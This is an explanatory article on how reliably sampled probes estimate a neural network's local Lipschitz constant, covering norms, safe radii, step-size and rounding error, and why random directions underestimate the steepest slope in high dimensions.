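# How reliable are sampled estimates of a large neural network's local Lipschitz constant?

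## Local Lipschitz constants and how they are probed

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that moving the input any distance moves the output at most L times as far. The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) describes a neural network's constant as a measure of its worst-case sensitivity to small perturbations. A network with a small constant is less vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them.

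A Lipschitz constant that holds for every input is usually far larger than the network's sensitivity near one particular input, so many applications use a local constant, which covers only a neighbourhood of that input. For a large network, nobody knows how to compute even the local constant exactly. It is usually estimated by perturbing the input repeatedly, measuring the ratio of output change to perturbation size, and keeping the largest ratio. These estimates tend to be too low.

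### The definition, for inputs and for weights

Take a network f, an input x₀, a radius r and a norm, that is, a way of measuring distance. The neighbourhood, or ball, consists of all points within distance r of x₀. The local Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad\text{for all } x, y \text{ in the ball.}$$

Both points can lie anywhere in the ball, and neither has to be the centre. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, allow different norms for inputs and outputs. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, call any L that satisfies the inequality a local Lipschitz constant and look for a small one. Reserving the term for the smallest L distinguishes the true value from bounds on it.

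The same inequality defines a local Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights if the inputs are held fixed and the network's weight vector θ varies in place of x. The function's value can then be the network's outputs on those inputs, or a single number computed from them, such as the average loss. The two constants address different practical questions. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) contrasts asking whether one network is safe on all inputs with asking "Are all nearby networks safe?" The second question matters to someone about to fine-tune a model who wants to know how far the weights can move before its behaviour degrades.

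Some outputs have no finite local Lipschitz constant. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) considers a language model's unsafe rate, the share of its replies that a judge labels unsafe, as a function of the weights. If the model samples its replies at random, the rate varies smoothly with the weights whenever the word probabilities do, although the constant may be large. If the model always picks the most likely next word, its reply can change abruptly when a small change in the weights makes a different word the most likely. The unsafe rate can then jump by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily small step in the weights, so the ratio of the change in the rate to the size of the step has no upper bound.

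A function of two variables is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Let

$$f(a,b) = 3a + 2b^2$$

on the ball of radius 1 around the origin, with ordinary Euclidean distance. Over the whole plane this function has no finite constant, because the b² term gets steeper without limit. (A network with several layers has the same problem as a function of its weights, since the layers multiply one another. In weight space a local constant is often the only kind there is.) On the ball the constant is finite, and the quickest way to find it is to look at slopes.

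### Why the constant equals the steepest slope

The Jacobian of f at a point is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs, and for a single output it is just the gradient. Its operator norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, in other words the slope of f at that point in the steepest direction. On a convex neighbourhood, meaning one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points, the local Lipschitz constant equals the largest operator norm of the Jacobian anywhere in the neighbourhood:

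$$L = \sup_{x \text{ in the ball}} \|J(x)\|.$$

The change in output from x to y accumulates from the slopes along the straight segment between them. None of these slopes exceeds the steepest slope in the ball, so the ratio of output change to distance cannot exceed it either. Conversely, a short enough step in the steepest direction, starting where the slope is close to its maximum, gives a ratio as close to that maximum as one likes.

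In the example, the gradient is (3, 4b), with length √(9 + 16b²). This length is 3 at the centre and grows with |b|. It reaches its maximum at the top and bottom of the ball, where b = ±1, so L = 5.

The first half of the argument requires a convex region. Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem for any open set, but their proof integrates along the segment between two points, so the segment must lie inside the set. In a horseshoe-shaped region, a function can increase gradually from one tip to the other and take very different values at the two tips, even though they are close together. The difference in value divided by the distance between the tips is then large, although the slope is small throughout the region. The theorem still holds for balls, the regions people use it on, because they are convex.

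Most modern networks are not smooth. A ReLU, the unit that outputs max(0, z), has a kink at z = 0, and a ReLU network has a kink wherever one of its units switches on or off. Jordan and Dimakis handle these kinks with Clarke's generalised Jacobian, which at a kink consists of the limits of the Jacobians at nearby smooth points, together with all weighted averages of those limits. A weighted average of matrices never has a larger norm than the largest norm among them, so the kinks don't raise the maximum. Between its kinks a ReLU network is linear in its input, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof for this case. The segment from x to y crosses finitely many linear pieces, and the change across each piece is at most the steepest slope times the length of the segment within it.

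Software can still compute the wrong gradient at a ReLU's kink. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2z − max(0, z) + max(0, −z). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but the PyTorch library assigns a ReLU the slope 0 at z = 0 and so returns 2 there. They prove that this kind of error can occur only for a set of weight settings with zero volume. It is not much of a practical worry, but it can make a gradient probe overestimate the true constant.

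### What the choice of norm does

The value of L depends on the norms used to measure changes in the input and output. If the output is a single number, the slope in the steepest direction is the gradient's length in the dual of the input norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If one measures an input change by its largest coordinate in absolute value (the ℓ∞ norm, common in work on adversarial images), the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If one measures the change by the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates (the ℓ1 norm), the dual norm is the largest absolute value among the gradient's entries.

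In the example, the steepest gradient in the ball is (3, 4) under all three norms, but the constant is 5 for the disc (ℓ2), 7 for the square (ℓ∞) and 4 for the diamond (ℓ1). These differences matter little in two dimensions. In d dimensions, however, the ℓ∞ constant of a given gradient can be √d times the Euclidean one, a factor of 28 for a 784-pixel image, so comparing two published constants without checking their norms can be misleading.

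### From constant to safe radius

People want the constant mostly because it turns into a distance. Suppose the network meets some requirement at the centre x₀, and let the margin m be the amount by which the output can change before it violates that requirement. For any x in the ball,

$$\|f(x)-f(x_0)\| \le L\,\|x-x_0\|,$$

and the right-hand side stays below m as long as x is closer to x₀ than m/L. That quotient is the safe radius. It carries a condition that is easy to drop: L describes only the ball of radius r, so the formula guarantees nothing beyond r, and the radius one may claim is the smaller of r and m/L. For a classifier, Zhang and colleagues give the same formula once per rival class. The margin is the gap between the winning score and the rival's, L is the constant of the difference between the two scores, and the smallest quotient decides.

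An estimate of L that is too low makes the radius too large in the same proportion. In the example, f is 0 at the centre, and suppose it must stay below 2.5. The true constant gives a safe radius of 2.5/5 = 0.5. An estimate of 2.5 gives a radius of 1, which covers the whole ball, but f is about 3.1 at (0.75, 0.66), just inside that ball. The first violations appear at a distance of 0.829, so the radius of 0.5 is cautious, as worst-case bounds tend to be. Even an estimate of 3, the exact slope at the centre, gives a radius of 0.833, which is slightly too large.

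### Three ways to probe

A probe is one evaluation of the network at a perturbed point, made to measure sensitivity. The change in output divided by the size of the perturbation is a secant slope.

**Finite differences in random directions.** This procedure needs nothing but the ability to run the network.

1. Pick a base point, usually the centre, and record the output there.
2. Draw a random direction u and scale it to length 1.
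3. Choose a step size h and run the network at x₀ + hu.
4. Divide the size of the output change by h.
5. Repeat with new directions, and perhaps new step sizes, and keep the largest slope.

The method works equally well on weights. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies it to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, fine-tuned by training 147,456 added weights. The output is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The experiment uses 100 random directions and seven step sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the length of the weight vector.

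**Ratios between pairs of points.** One way to estimate the constant is to compute the ratio of output distance to input distance for many pairs of points and report the maximum. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a simple approach for any black-box function, and note that it may underestimate the constant unless the sample size goes to infinity. The pairs can be random or come from a dataset. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 100 to 1,000 pairs of data samples at a series of weight vectors within a ball around the initial model, so it measures sensitivity to inputs while also letting the weights vary. The paper reports an average and a maximum, and wrongly labels the maximum an upper bound. The largest ratio in a sample is at most the true constant, so it is a lower bound.

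Another drawback of data points is that they are often far apart. A secant slope is the average slope along the segment between two points, so positive and negative slopes can cancel. In the example, the function has the same value at (0, −0.8) and (0, 0.8), so the secant slope between them is 0, although the slope at each point is about 4.4.

**Gradient norms at sampled points.** Backpropagation computes the gradient of a single output in one backward pass. The gradient's dual norm is the steepest slope at that point, so there is no need to search over directions or choose a step size. Jordan and Dimakis include this method in their comparisons, taking the maximum over randomly selected points. For a network with many outputs, the steepest slope is the operator norm of the full Jacobian, which power iteration (repeated multiplication by the Jacobian and its transpose) can approximate. The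 method requires access to the network's internals and an output that backpropagation can differentiate.

### Three errors in one example

A single finite-difference probe of f(a, b) = 3a + 2b² starts at the centre and takes a step of h = 0.5 in the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). This reaches the point (0.3, 0.4), where f = 0.9 + 0.32 = 1.22. The secant slope is 1.22/0.5 = 2.44, a little under half the true constant of 5. Different parts of this shortfall have different causes.

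Step error, which can raise or lower the estimate, comes from using a finite step and, on a real computer, from finite-precision arithmetic. For a step of size h, the slope in this direction is 1.8 + 1.28h, so an infinitely small step would have given 1.8. The step error here is +0.64, which happens to help the estimate. If the draw had been −u, the slope would have been 1.8 − 0.64 = 1.16.

Direction error is the shortfall from not probing the steepest direction at the point. At the centre, the steepest direction is (1, 0), with a slope of 3. The slope in the probe's direction is 1.8, so the direction error is 1.2.

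Location error is the shortfall from not probing a steepest point of the neighbourhood. The steepest points here are (0, 1) and (0, −1), where the slope is 5. The slope at the centre is 3, so probing only the centre gives a location error of 2.

The books balance:

$$5 - 2.44 = 2 + 1.2 - 0.64.$$

The procedures differ in which of these errors they are subject to. Shrinking the step reduces step error until rounding error dominates, but it doesn't reduce direction or location error. Computing the gradient norm at the centre removes both step and direction error and gives 3. Computing it at more points also reduces location error, by an amount that depends on which points are sampled. At (0, 0.5), for example, the gradient norm is about 3.6. With only two variables, sampling would soon find a value close to 5.

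### The chain of inequalities

Leaving step error aside, the quantities stand in a fixed order:

$$\text{slope in a random direction} \;\le\; \text{steepest slope at the sampled points} \;\le\; \text{true constant} \;\le\; \text{certified upper bound}.$$

In the example, the chain can be 1.8 ≤ 3 ≤ 5 ≤ 7. The last number is a certified upper bound, meaning that it has been proved to be at least as large as the true constant over the whole neighbourhood. The proof here is that the term 3a has constant 3, the term 2b² has constant 4 on this ball, and the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. The bound is 40% too high because it ignores that the two terms are steepest in different directions. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) obtains a classic bound for networks that also ignores differences in direction. It multiplies the operator norms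 of the layers, as if each layer's steepest direction fed exactly into the next one's.

A large step can violate the first inequality. With h = 1, the probe above returns 3.08, more than the steepest slope at the centre, because the step reaches a region where the function is steeper. But by definition, no secant slope between two points in the ball can exceed the true constant. A sampled estimate is the largest slope over a finite set of probes, so it is a lower bound on that constant, apart from rounding errors and occasional exceptions at kinks. More probes can raise the estimate, but they cannot make it an upper bound, which is required to compute a safe radius.

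People have tried to correct for sampled estimates falling below the true constant in two ways. Some multiply the estimate by a safety factor above one, hoping that the product exceeds the true constant. Others use extreme value theory, the statistics of sample maxima, to extrapolate from the largest observed slopes to the largest possible one. Neither method yields a certified upper bound by itself.

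### Why nobody simply computes it

A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many pieces, so in principle one could find the exact constant by listing the pieces that meet the ball and taking the steepest slope, but there can be too many pieces to list. One hidden layer of 100 units on ten inputs can cut the input space into about 19 trillion pieces, and the count grows exponentially with the number of inputs and with depth.

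No method avoids this in general. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Euclidean constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for many problems for which none has been found in decades. Froese and colleagues extended this to every ℓp norm. They also showed that listing the pieces is essentially the best possible algorithm under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that a basic logic problem (3SAT) has no sub-exponential solution. Restricting the architecture helps only to a limited extent. For networks that are convex functions of their input, the ℓ1 constant can be computed in polynomial time. But Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, found that the problem is hard even with two layers for every rational p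 strictly between 1 and infinity, including the Euclidean case.

Approximating the constant is also hard in the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis showed, under the same hypothesis, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network's description, for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. For three-layer networks, Froese and colleagues report that approximation within any factor is NP-hard. One can build such a network so that its output is zero everywhere unless a given graph contains a certain pattern of connections, in which case the output is positive somewhere. The constant is then positive if the pattern exists and zero otherwise, so any multiplicative approximation would reveal whether it exists. A random probe of such a network would most likely land where the output is flat, even if the pattern exists.

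These are worst-case theorems about networks constructed to be difficult, and trained networks may well be easier. Jordan and Dimakis use integer programming to compute exact constants for trained networks with a few dozen hidden units. They think the method is unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers, let alone to language models with billions of weights.

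## How the step size changes a finite-difference estimate

Estimating a large network's local Lipschitz constant by finite differences requires choosing a step size h. A large step averages over steep and flat stretches, so it can miss the steep ones. With a small step, the output changes very little, and dividing that change by h magnifies any rounding error in it.

### A long step averages the slope

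Let D(t) be the directional derivative at the point x₀ + tu, meaning the slope that an infinitely small step in the direction u would give there. For a single output, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

$$\frac{f(x_0+hu)-f(x_0)}{h} = \frac{1}{h}\int_0^h D(t)\,dt.$$

The secant slope is therefore the average of D along the segment. If a network has several outputs, the values of D are vectors that may point in different directions, so they can partly cancel in the average.

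Suppose a function's slope along a segment of length 1 is 10 on a stretch of length 0.01 and 1 everywhere else. A finite-difference step across the whole segment gives a slope estimate of 1.09. A step of 0.02 that covers the steep stretch gives 5.5, and only a step entirely inside the stretch gives 10. Repeating the full-length step doesn't improve the estimate, because it gives 1.09 every time.

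Steep stretches can be very short in a ReLU network. The slope along a line is constant until some unit switches on or off, and with hundreds of thousands of units, the first switch may be only a tiny distance away.

### A short step amplifies rounding error

Shrinking the step size h reduces truncation error, which comes from using a finite step, but increases round-off error, because computers store numbers with limited precision. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes this trade-off.

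Let M be the largest absolute value of the second derivative along the segment. By Taylor's theorem, the secant slope differs from the slope at the starting point by at most Mh/2. Let η be the largest error in a computed output. The difference between two outputs can then be wrong by 2η, and dividing by h gives

$$|\text{step error}| \le \frac{Mh}{2} + \frac{2\eta}{h}.$$

The first term grows with h and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest where its derivative, M/2 − 2η/h², is zero:

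$$h^* = 2\sqrt{\eta/M}, \qquad |\text{step error at } h^*| \le 2\sqrt{\eta M}.$$

A step ten times too long or too short makes the bound about five times worse. The same reasoning applies in weight space. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates second derivatives of the loss from differences between gradients, and the rounding error is also proportional to 1/h.

To put numbers in, take the earlier probe of f(a, b) = 3a + 2b², from the centre in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and add 1 to the function's output. This changes none of the slopes, but it moves the outputs to a range where rounding matters. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 0.00000012 apart. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for language models, they are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer rounds only the final output, η is half of that spacing. The second derivative along the probe's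 direction is 2.56, which gives:

- in float32, a best step of 0.0003 and an error of at most 0.0008;
- in bfloat16, a best step of 0.078 and an error of at most 0.2, or 11% of the true slope of 1.8.

A real network also rounds at every intermediate operation. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) models each rounding as multiplying the exact result by 1 + δ, with |δ| no larger than the format's machine precision. If these errors build up to 100 times the final rounding error, the best step size and the estimate's error at that step size both grow tenfold. The bfloat16 error bound is then 2, which is larger than the slope.

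Mikulski and Uhl (2026), in *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, measured this trade-off on a small, randomly initialised network with four hidden layers, using automatic differentiation as the reference. They used central differences, which compare f(x₀ + hu) with f(x₀ − hu). The truncation error of a central difference is proportional to h² rather than h, which allows longer steps. Their error curves have the predicted V shape in all three number formats they tested. In bfloat16 the best step was about 0.3, comparable to the size of the whole input domain, and they concluded that the format has "no usable window". That conclusion applies to solving differential equations, which requires accurate derivatives. Estimating a slope to within a factor of two could tolerate more error.

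### Rounding can push an estimate above the true constant

Rounding doesn't always make an estimate too low. The table shows the example probe at five step sizes, assuming that arithmetic is exact and only the final output is rounded to bfloat16. The last two columns differ only in the constant added to the function.

| Step h | Exact secant slope | bfloat16, output 1 at the centre | bfloat16, output 1.0039 at the centre |
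|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.80 | 0 | 7.81 |
| 0.003 | 1.80 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 0.01 | 1.81 | 1.56 | 2.34 |
| 0.1 | 1.93 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

At h = 0.001, the output changes by 0.0018, less than a quarter of the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers. The rounded output changes only if the starting value is close enough to a rounding boundary. In one column it stays the same, giving a slope of 0, while in the other it jumps by a full gap, giving a slope of 7.81, well above the true constant of 5. Step error can therefore make the estimate too low or too high, and a sampled estimate is a lower bound only if rounding is negligible or has been allowed for.

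Language models behave similarly. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) distinguishes three regimes by perturbation size. For the smallest perturbations, the output stays identical to the last bit. For larger ones, rounding error dominates, and for the largest, the change in input outweighs the noise. The paper also finds that sensitivity in a given direction depends on the size of the perturbation rather than on the Jacobian, even though the Jacobian's stretching factors vary by five orders of magnitude. A probe in the rounding-dominated regime therefore gives little information about which directions are steep.

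### Steps too small to store

Rounding also affects the perturbed point. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) bounds the output error by two terms, one for rounding the result and one for rounding the input. The input term is Lε‖x‖, where ε is the relative rounding error. In bfloat16, ε is up to 0.4%, so if the step is 1% of the input's length, rounding the perturbed input can shift the slope by up to 39% of L. Much of this error can be avoided by subtracting the stored starting point from the stored perturbed point in higher precision, then dividing the change in output by the length of that difference instead of the intended step length h.

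The same problem affects weights, where it can erase the perturbation. If a model's weights are typically about 0.02 in size, perturbing them in a random direction by 0.1% of the weight vector's length should move each weight by roughly 0.00002. But bfloat16 numbers near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart, so only about two in a thousand weights of that size would move far enough to round to a new value. Smaller weights have finer spacing and would change more often, so the stored perturbation differs from the intended one in both direction and length. Loading the weights into float32 before perturbing them solves this but uses more memory.

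With 4-bit weights, the gaps are far larger. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scheme, which divides the range of a group of 64 or 128 weights into 2ᴺ − 1 equal intervals for N-bit storage. If a group runs from −0.06 to 0.06, four bits give 15 intervals of 0.008. A weight must move by more than 0.004, a fifth of its typical size, before it rounds to a different value. Perturbing all the weights by less than that and rounding them back to the same grid leaves the model unchanged, so every estimated slope is exactly 0. The shortest possible step moves one weight by one interval, so h can't be made small.

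One can still probe a 4-bit model by perturbing its inputs, since the usable range of h then depends on the precision of the inputs and intermediate results. One can also convert the weights back to floating point and perturb those, or perturb added fine-tuning weights stored in a finer format. A model with weights perturbed in either way generally can't be stored in four bits, which matters if the question is about nearby 4-bit models. An estimate made before quantisation may not hold afterwards. Xu and colleagues found that the input gradients of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, rose noticeably at 3 bits even though the quantisation loss remained minimal.

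### Noise from run to run

The same network can return slightly different outputs for the same input because parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order between runs, and the order affects floating-point rounding. Changing the batch size can have the same effect. If each output has random noise with standard deviation σ, the difference between two runs has noise of about 1.4σ, and dividing by h gives an error that is again proportional to 1/h. A step is too small if the real change in output does not clearly exceed this noise.

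Taking the maximum over many probes increases the error from noise, because it favours probes whose estimates the noise has raised. Among 100 probes with independent, normally distributed noise, the largest upward error is typically about 2.5 standard deviations. Measuring the length of a vector of outputs also biases the slope upwards, since noise gives the difference a positive length even if the function is flat. With 32,000 output scores and independent noise of 0.001 in each, two runs at the same point would differ by about 0.25. At h = 0.01, noise alone would then produce a slope of about 25.

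Deterministic software settings remove the variation between runs but not the rounding error. If the model samples its replies, the noise is usually much larger. For example, a rate of 10% measured on 400 replies has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Always choosing the most likely word avoids this noise, but then the text can change abruptly, and no step size gives a stable slope across an abrupt change.

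### AlexNet and GoogLeNet

An older experiment on two image classifiers shows how much long steps can underestimate the Lipschitz constant. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) tested the convolutional layers of AlexNet and GoogLeNet, trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They drew a million random pairs of ImageNet images and divided the distance between the outputs by the distance between the images. The largest ratio was 0.00732 for AlexNet and 0.0484 for GoogLeNet.

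They then computed AlexNet's local slopes from its Jacobian. For each of 500 random images, they found which units were active, multiplied the matching parts of the layers' matrices, and took the operator norm of the product. The norms lay between 0.2 and 1.6, with a reported maximum of 1.44. The paper puts the gap between this maximum and the ratio from image pairs at about three orders of magnitude, but the printed figures differ by a factor of about 200, which is closer to two orders of magnitude.

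The gap arises partly because two photographs are far apart, and partly because the line between them is unlikely to follow the steepest direction at either end. To isolate the effect of distance, Zou and colleagues moved an image along its own steepest direction and varied the step size h. The ratio approached the Jacobian's value slowly, and only as h became very small. They noted that ImageNet images are much further apart than 10⁻⁵.

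If steps that short are necessary, float32 would be of little use here. A perturbation of length 10⁻⁵, spread over about 150,000 pixel values, changes a typical value by less than 3 × 10⁻⁸. Near a pixel value of 100, float32 numbers are about 8 × 10⁻⁶ apart, so rounding would usually erase the change. The steep stretch would lie below the usable range of h, and only higher precision or the Jacobian itself could find it.

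The slope over long distances still matters in practice. On 50 images, the smallest step along the steepest direction that changed AlexNet's label was around 1,000 long, or about 1% of the image's length. At that distance the ratio was much lower than the Jacobian's value, so a safe radius computed from the slope at the image would have been very cautious. The steepest direction still fooled the network more effectively than most of the 1,000 random directions tried for each image.

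### A sweep over weight neighbourhoods

The more recent *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* varies the radius of a neighbourhood in weight space, starting from RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights. It tests ten radii, from zero to the furthest the weights moved in ten epochs of fine-tuning. At each radius, it perturbs the trainable weights in 100 random directions and takes each perturbed model's largest ratio over the same data pairs. The average and maximum below are across these perturbed models.

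| Layers perturbed | Data pairs | Largest radius | Average ratio, from zero to largest radius | Maximum ratio, from zero to largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5 and 11 | 1,000 | 0.174 | 0.020724 to 0.020732 | 0.020724 to 0.021081 |
| 0 and 11 | 100 | 0.189 | 0.014479 to 0.014491 | 0.014479 to 0.014712 |

The averages rise by less than 0.1% and the maxima by less than 2%. The paper takes this as a sign that the model remains stable under small to moderate perturbations. Such small increases are evidence that random changes to the weights barely affect these ratios. But the ratios measure sensitivity to inputs, so they don't show how far the output moves per unit of weight change. The distances between inputs also stay fixed, so a steep stretch of the function much shorter than the distance between two data points would be as hard to detect here as it was with pairs of photographs.

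The maxima rise in almost equal steps from one radius to the next. That would be surprising if each radius had 100 new random directions, as the published pseudocode specifies. Reusing the same directions at every radius would explain the even steps, and would mean the ten radii are not independent tests.

### Choosing the step size

The best-step formula depends on M and η, which are usually unknown for a large network. It is more practical to measure the slope at many step sizes and look for a range where the slope hardly changes.

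1. Run the unperturbed network repeatedly, with the precision, hardware and batch size planned for the probes, and record how much the output varies. Compare a few outputs with a higher-precision run too, because identical outputs can share the same rounding error.
2. Fix a set of directions and use them at every step size, so that differences between steps don't come from the draw. Space the steps evenly on a logarithmic scale, starting from the radius of the neighbourhood and going down until noise dominates. Mikulski and Uhl suggest 50 candidates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹ for float32, but the right range depends on the scale of the inputs or weights.
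3. Divide each output change by the length of the perturbation as stored.
4. Plot the slope against h for each direction and look for a plateau, ideally one that spans at least a factor of ten. Scatter that grows as h shrinks indicates noise. A steady drift at large h indicates that the slope changes along the segment.
5. Where backpropagation is available, compare the plateau with the exact directional derivative for a few directions. Mikulski and Uhl choose their step this way, picking the candidate with the smallest error against automatic differentiation. If there is no plateau, raise the precision or use gradients instead.
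6. Repeat the sweep when the model changes. In Mikulski and Uhl's training runs, recalibrating every 4,000 iterations worked as well as recalibrating at every iteration, but errors rose when the interval was 10,000.

When each function evaluation takes a lot of compute, an automatic search for the step size may reduce the number needed. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) describes a search for noisy functions, designed to find a near-optimal step with as few evaluations as possible.

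The plateau gives the slope at the starting point, but a higher slope at a longer step is worth keeping because, noise aside, it is a better lower bound on the true constant. A reading is suspect when noise could account for much of the slope. If η bounds the error in each output, subtracting 2η/h from a measured slope gives a valid lower bound, provided that both stored points lie in the neighbourhood. A report of the estimate should include the slopes at every h in the sweep, the measured noise and the numerical format, so that readers can check whether the largest slope comes from the network or from the arithmetic.

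## Why random directions miss the steepest one

Even with a good step size, a finite-difference estimate can be far too low, because a random direction is almost never close to the steepest one. The underestimate is mild with two variables. In the earlier example, the slope was 1.8 in the probe's direction and 3 in the steepest direction. With hundreds of thousands of inputs or weights, the slope in a random direction is typically well under 1% of the steepest slope at the same point.

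### The slope in a random direction

If a network has a single output and gradient g at the probed point, a very short step in the unit direction u gives the slope |g·u|, which is the length of g times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between g and u. When u is uniformly random, all directions are equally likely, so we can rotate the axes until g points along the first one. The measured slope divided by the steepest slope is then |u₁|, the absolute value of the first coordinate of a random unit vector.

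To draw such a vector, take d independent standard normal numbers z₁, …, z_d and divide them by their joint length. This gives

$$u_1^2 = \frac{z_1^2}{z_1^2 + (z_2^2 + \dots + z_d^2)}.$$

The numerator has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and the bracket has an independent one with d − 1. The share that one chi-squared variable contributes to such a sum has a beta distribution, so

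$$\left(\frac{|g\cdot u|}{\|g\|}\right)^2 \sim \text{Beta}\!\left(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{d-1}{2}\right).$$

*Wilkinson's bus* (2019), which studies how sensitive eigenvalues are to errors, relies on the same link between beta variables and the projected lengths of random unit vectors.

The squared coordinates of u add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The average of |u₁| itself is

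$$\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((d+1)/2)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} \approx \frac{0.8}{\sqrt d},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. In high dimensions |u₁| behaves like |z|/√d for a standard normal z, and half of all random directions give less than 0.67/√d.

A probe's estimate is within a factor of two of the true slope if its direction lies within 60° of g or −g. In two dimensions, two thirds of all directions meet this condition. The table gives the probability that a random direction meets it in higher dimensions.

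| Number of variables d | Average share of the steepest slope | Chance that one direction finds at least half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 12% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁴ |

The average share of the steepest slope that a random direction captures falls only as 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. But the chance that a random direction captures at least half of that slope, which requires lying within 60° of the steepest direction, falls exponentially. Each extra dimension multiplies that chance by roughly 0.87, the sine of 60°.

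The √d factor comes from using Euclidean distance, and other norms can behave differently. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which counts only the largest coordinate of a change, the steepest perturbation moves every input by the full allowed amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. A probe with random signs matches the steepest slope if the gradient has only one non-zero entry, but again measures only about 0.8/√d of it if the entries are all about the same size. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, reports the √d factor for linear classifiers if their weights are random, which rules out a gradient concentrated on a few inputs.

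### Taking the largest of many slopes

Trying more directions and keeping the largest slope improves the estimate slowly, because the largest of k normal variables grows only like √(2 ln k). Doubling the largest slope takes roughly k⁴ directions instead of k.

The GPT-2 experiment used 100 random directions in dimension d = 147,456, so √d = 384. Each direction captures a share |z|/384 of the gradient norm. The largest of 100 independent values of |z| has a median of 2.70 and a mean of 2.75, so the best direction typically captures about 1/140 of the gradient norm.

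Multiplying the best slope by 140 would therefore fall short of the gradient norm about half the time. For 95% confidence, the multiplier must be based on a value c that all 100 values of |z| fall below only 5% of the time. Each value must then fall below c with probability 0.05^(1/100) = 0.9705, which gives c = 2.18 and a multiplier of 384/2.18 = 176, or about 180.

The same calculation for other numbers of directions gives:

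| Random directions | Median share found by the best | Multiplier for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/570 | 6,100 |
| 10 | 1/210 | 340 |
| 100 | 1/142 | 176 |
| 1,000 | 1/113 | 129 |
| 10,000 | 1/97 | 106 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/77 | 82 |

The steepest slope found by sampling a million random directions is less than twice the steepest found by sampling a hundred. Finding a direction at least half as steep as the steepest one would take, on average, so many draws that the number has more than 9,000 digits.

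The fraction of the gradient norm that random directions capture depends on the dimension d of the space they are drawn from. If someone perturbed all 124 million of GPT-2's original weights instead of a small set of added ones, √d would be about 11,100, and the slope along the steepest of 100 random directions would typically be 1/4,000 of the gradient norm. These figures overstate the procedure's accuracy because they leave out location error.

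Close agreement between the slopes along random directions does not show that the estimate is accurate either. If 100 draws all give slopes between zero and 0.7% of the gradient norm, they match what the beta distribution predicts for an ordinary gradient, and a second batch of 100 would look much the same.

### Combining the slopes

Keeping only the largest slope throws away most of the information in the probes. Suppose the k directions are perpendicular to one another, as random directions in high dimensions nearly are. The k slopes are then the coordinates of the gradient within the subspace that the directions span. The square root of the sum of their squares is the length of the gradient's projection onto that subspace, and typically

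$$\sqrt{(g\cdot u_1)^2 + \dots + (g\cdot u_k)^2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}\;\|g\|.$$

For the 100 directions above, this is 10/384, or about 1/38 of the gradient norm, instead of 1/140. It is still a lower bound, because it equals the slope in an actual direction, the sum of the probe directions weighted by their signed slopes. One extra probe in that direction can confirm it. If k reaches d, the projection is the whole gradient, so 147,456 perpendicular probes would recover the gradient norm exactly, apart from step error. The steepest of 147,456 random directions would typically have a slope 1/84 as large.

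The projected length is also predictable, so one can scale it up to estimate the full length. Kenney and Laub (1994) developed this idea in *Small-Sample Statistical Condition Estimates for General Matrix Functions* to measure how sensitive a matrix computation is to errors in its input. With one probe, their estimate is the slope divided by the average share from the beta distribution. With several, they make the directions perpendicular, combine the slopes as above and divide by the average length of the corresponding projection. The chance of being wrong by a given factor falls in inverse proportion to that factor raised to the power of the number of probes.

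*Backward Errors and Small Sample Condition Estimation for ⋆-Sylveter Equations* (2016) restates the formulas for the chance of missing the gradient norm by more than a factor γ, which is about 2/(πγ) with one probe and π/(4γ²) with two. For γ = 10, the chance is 6% with one probe, 0.8% with two, and 0.1% with three. These chances don't depend on the dimension d, which enters only through the known scaling factor.

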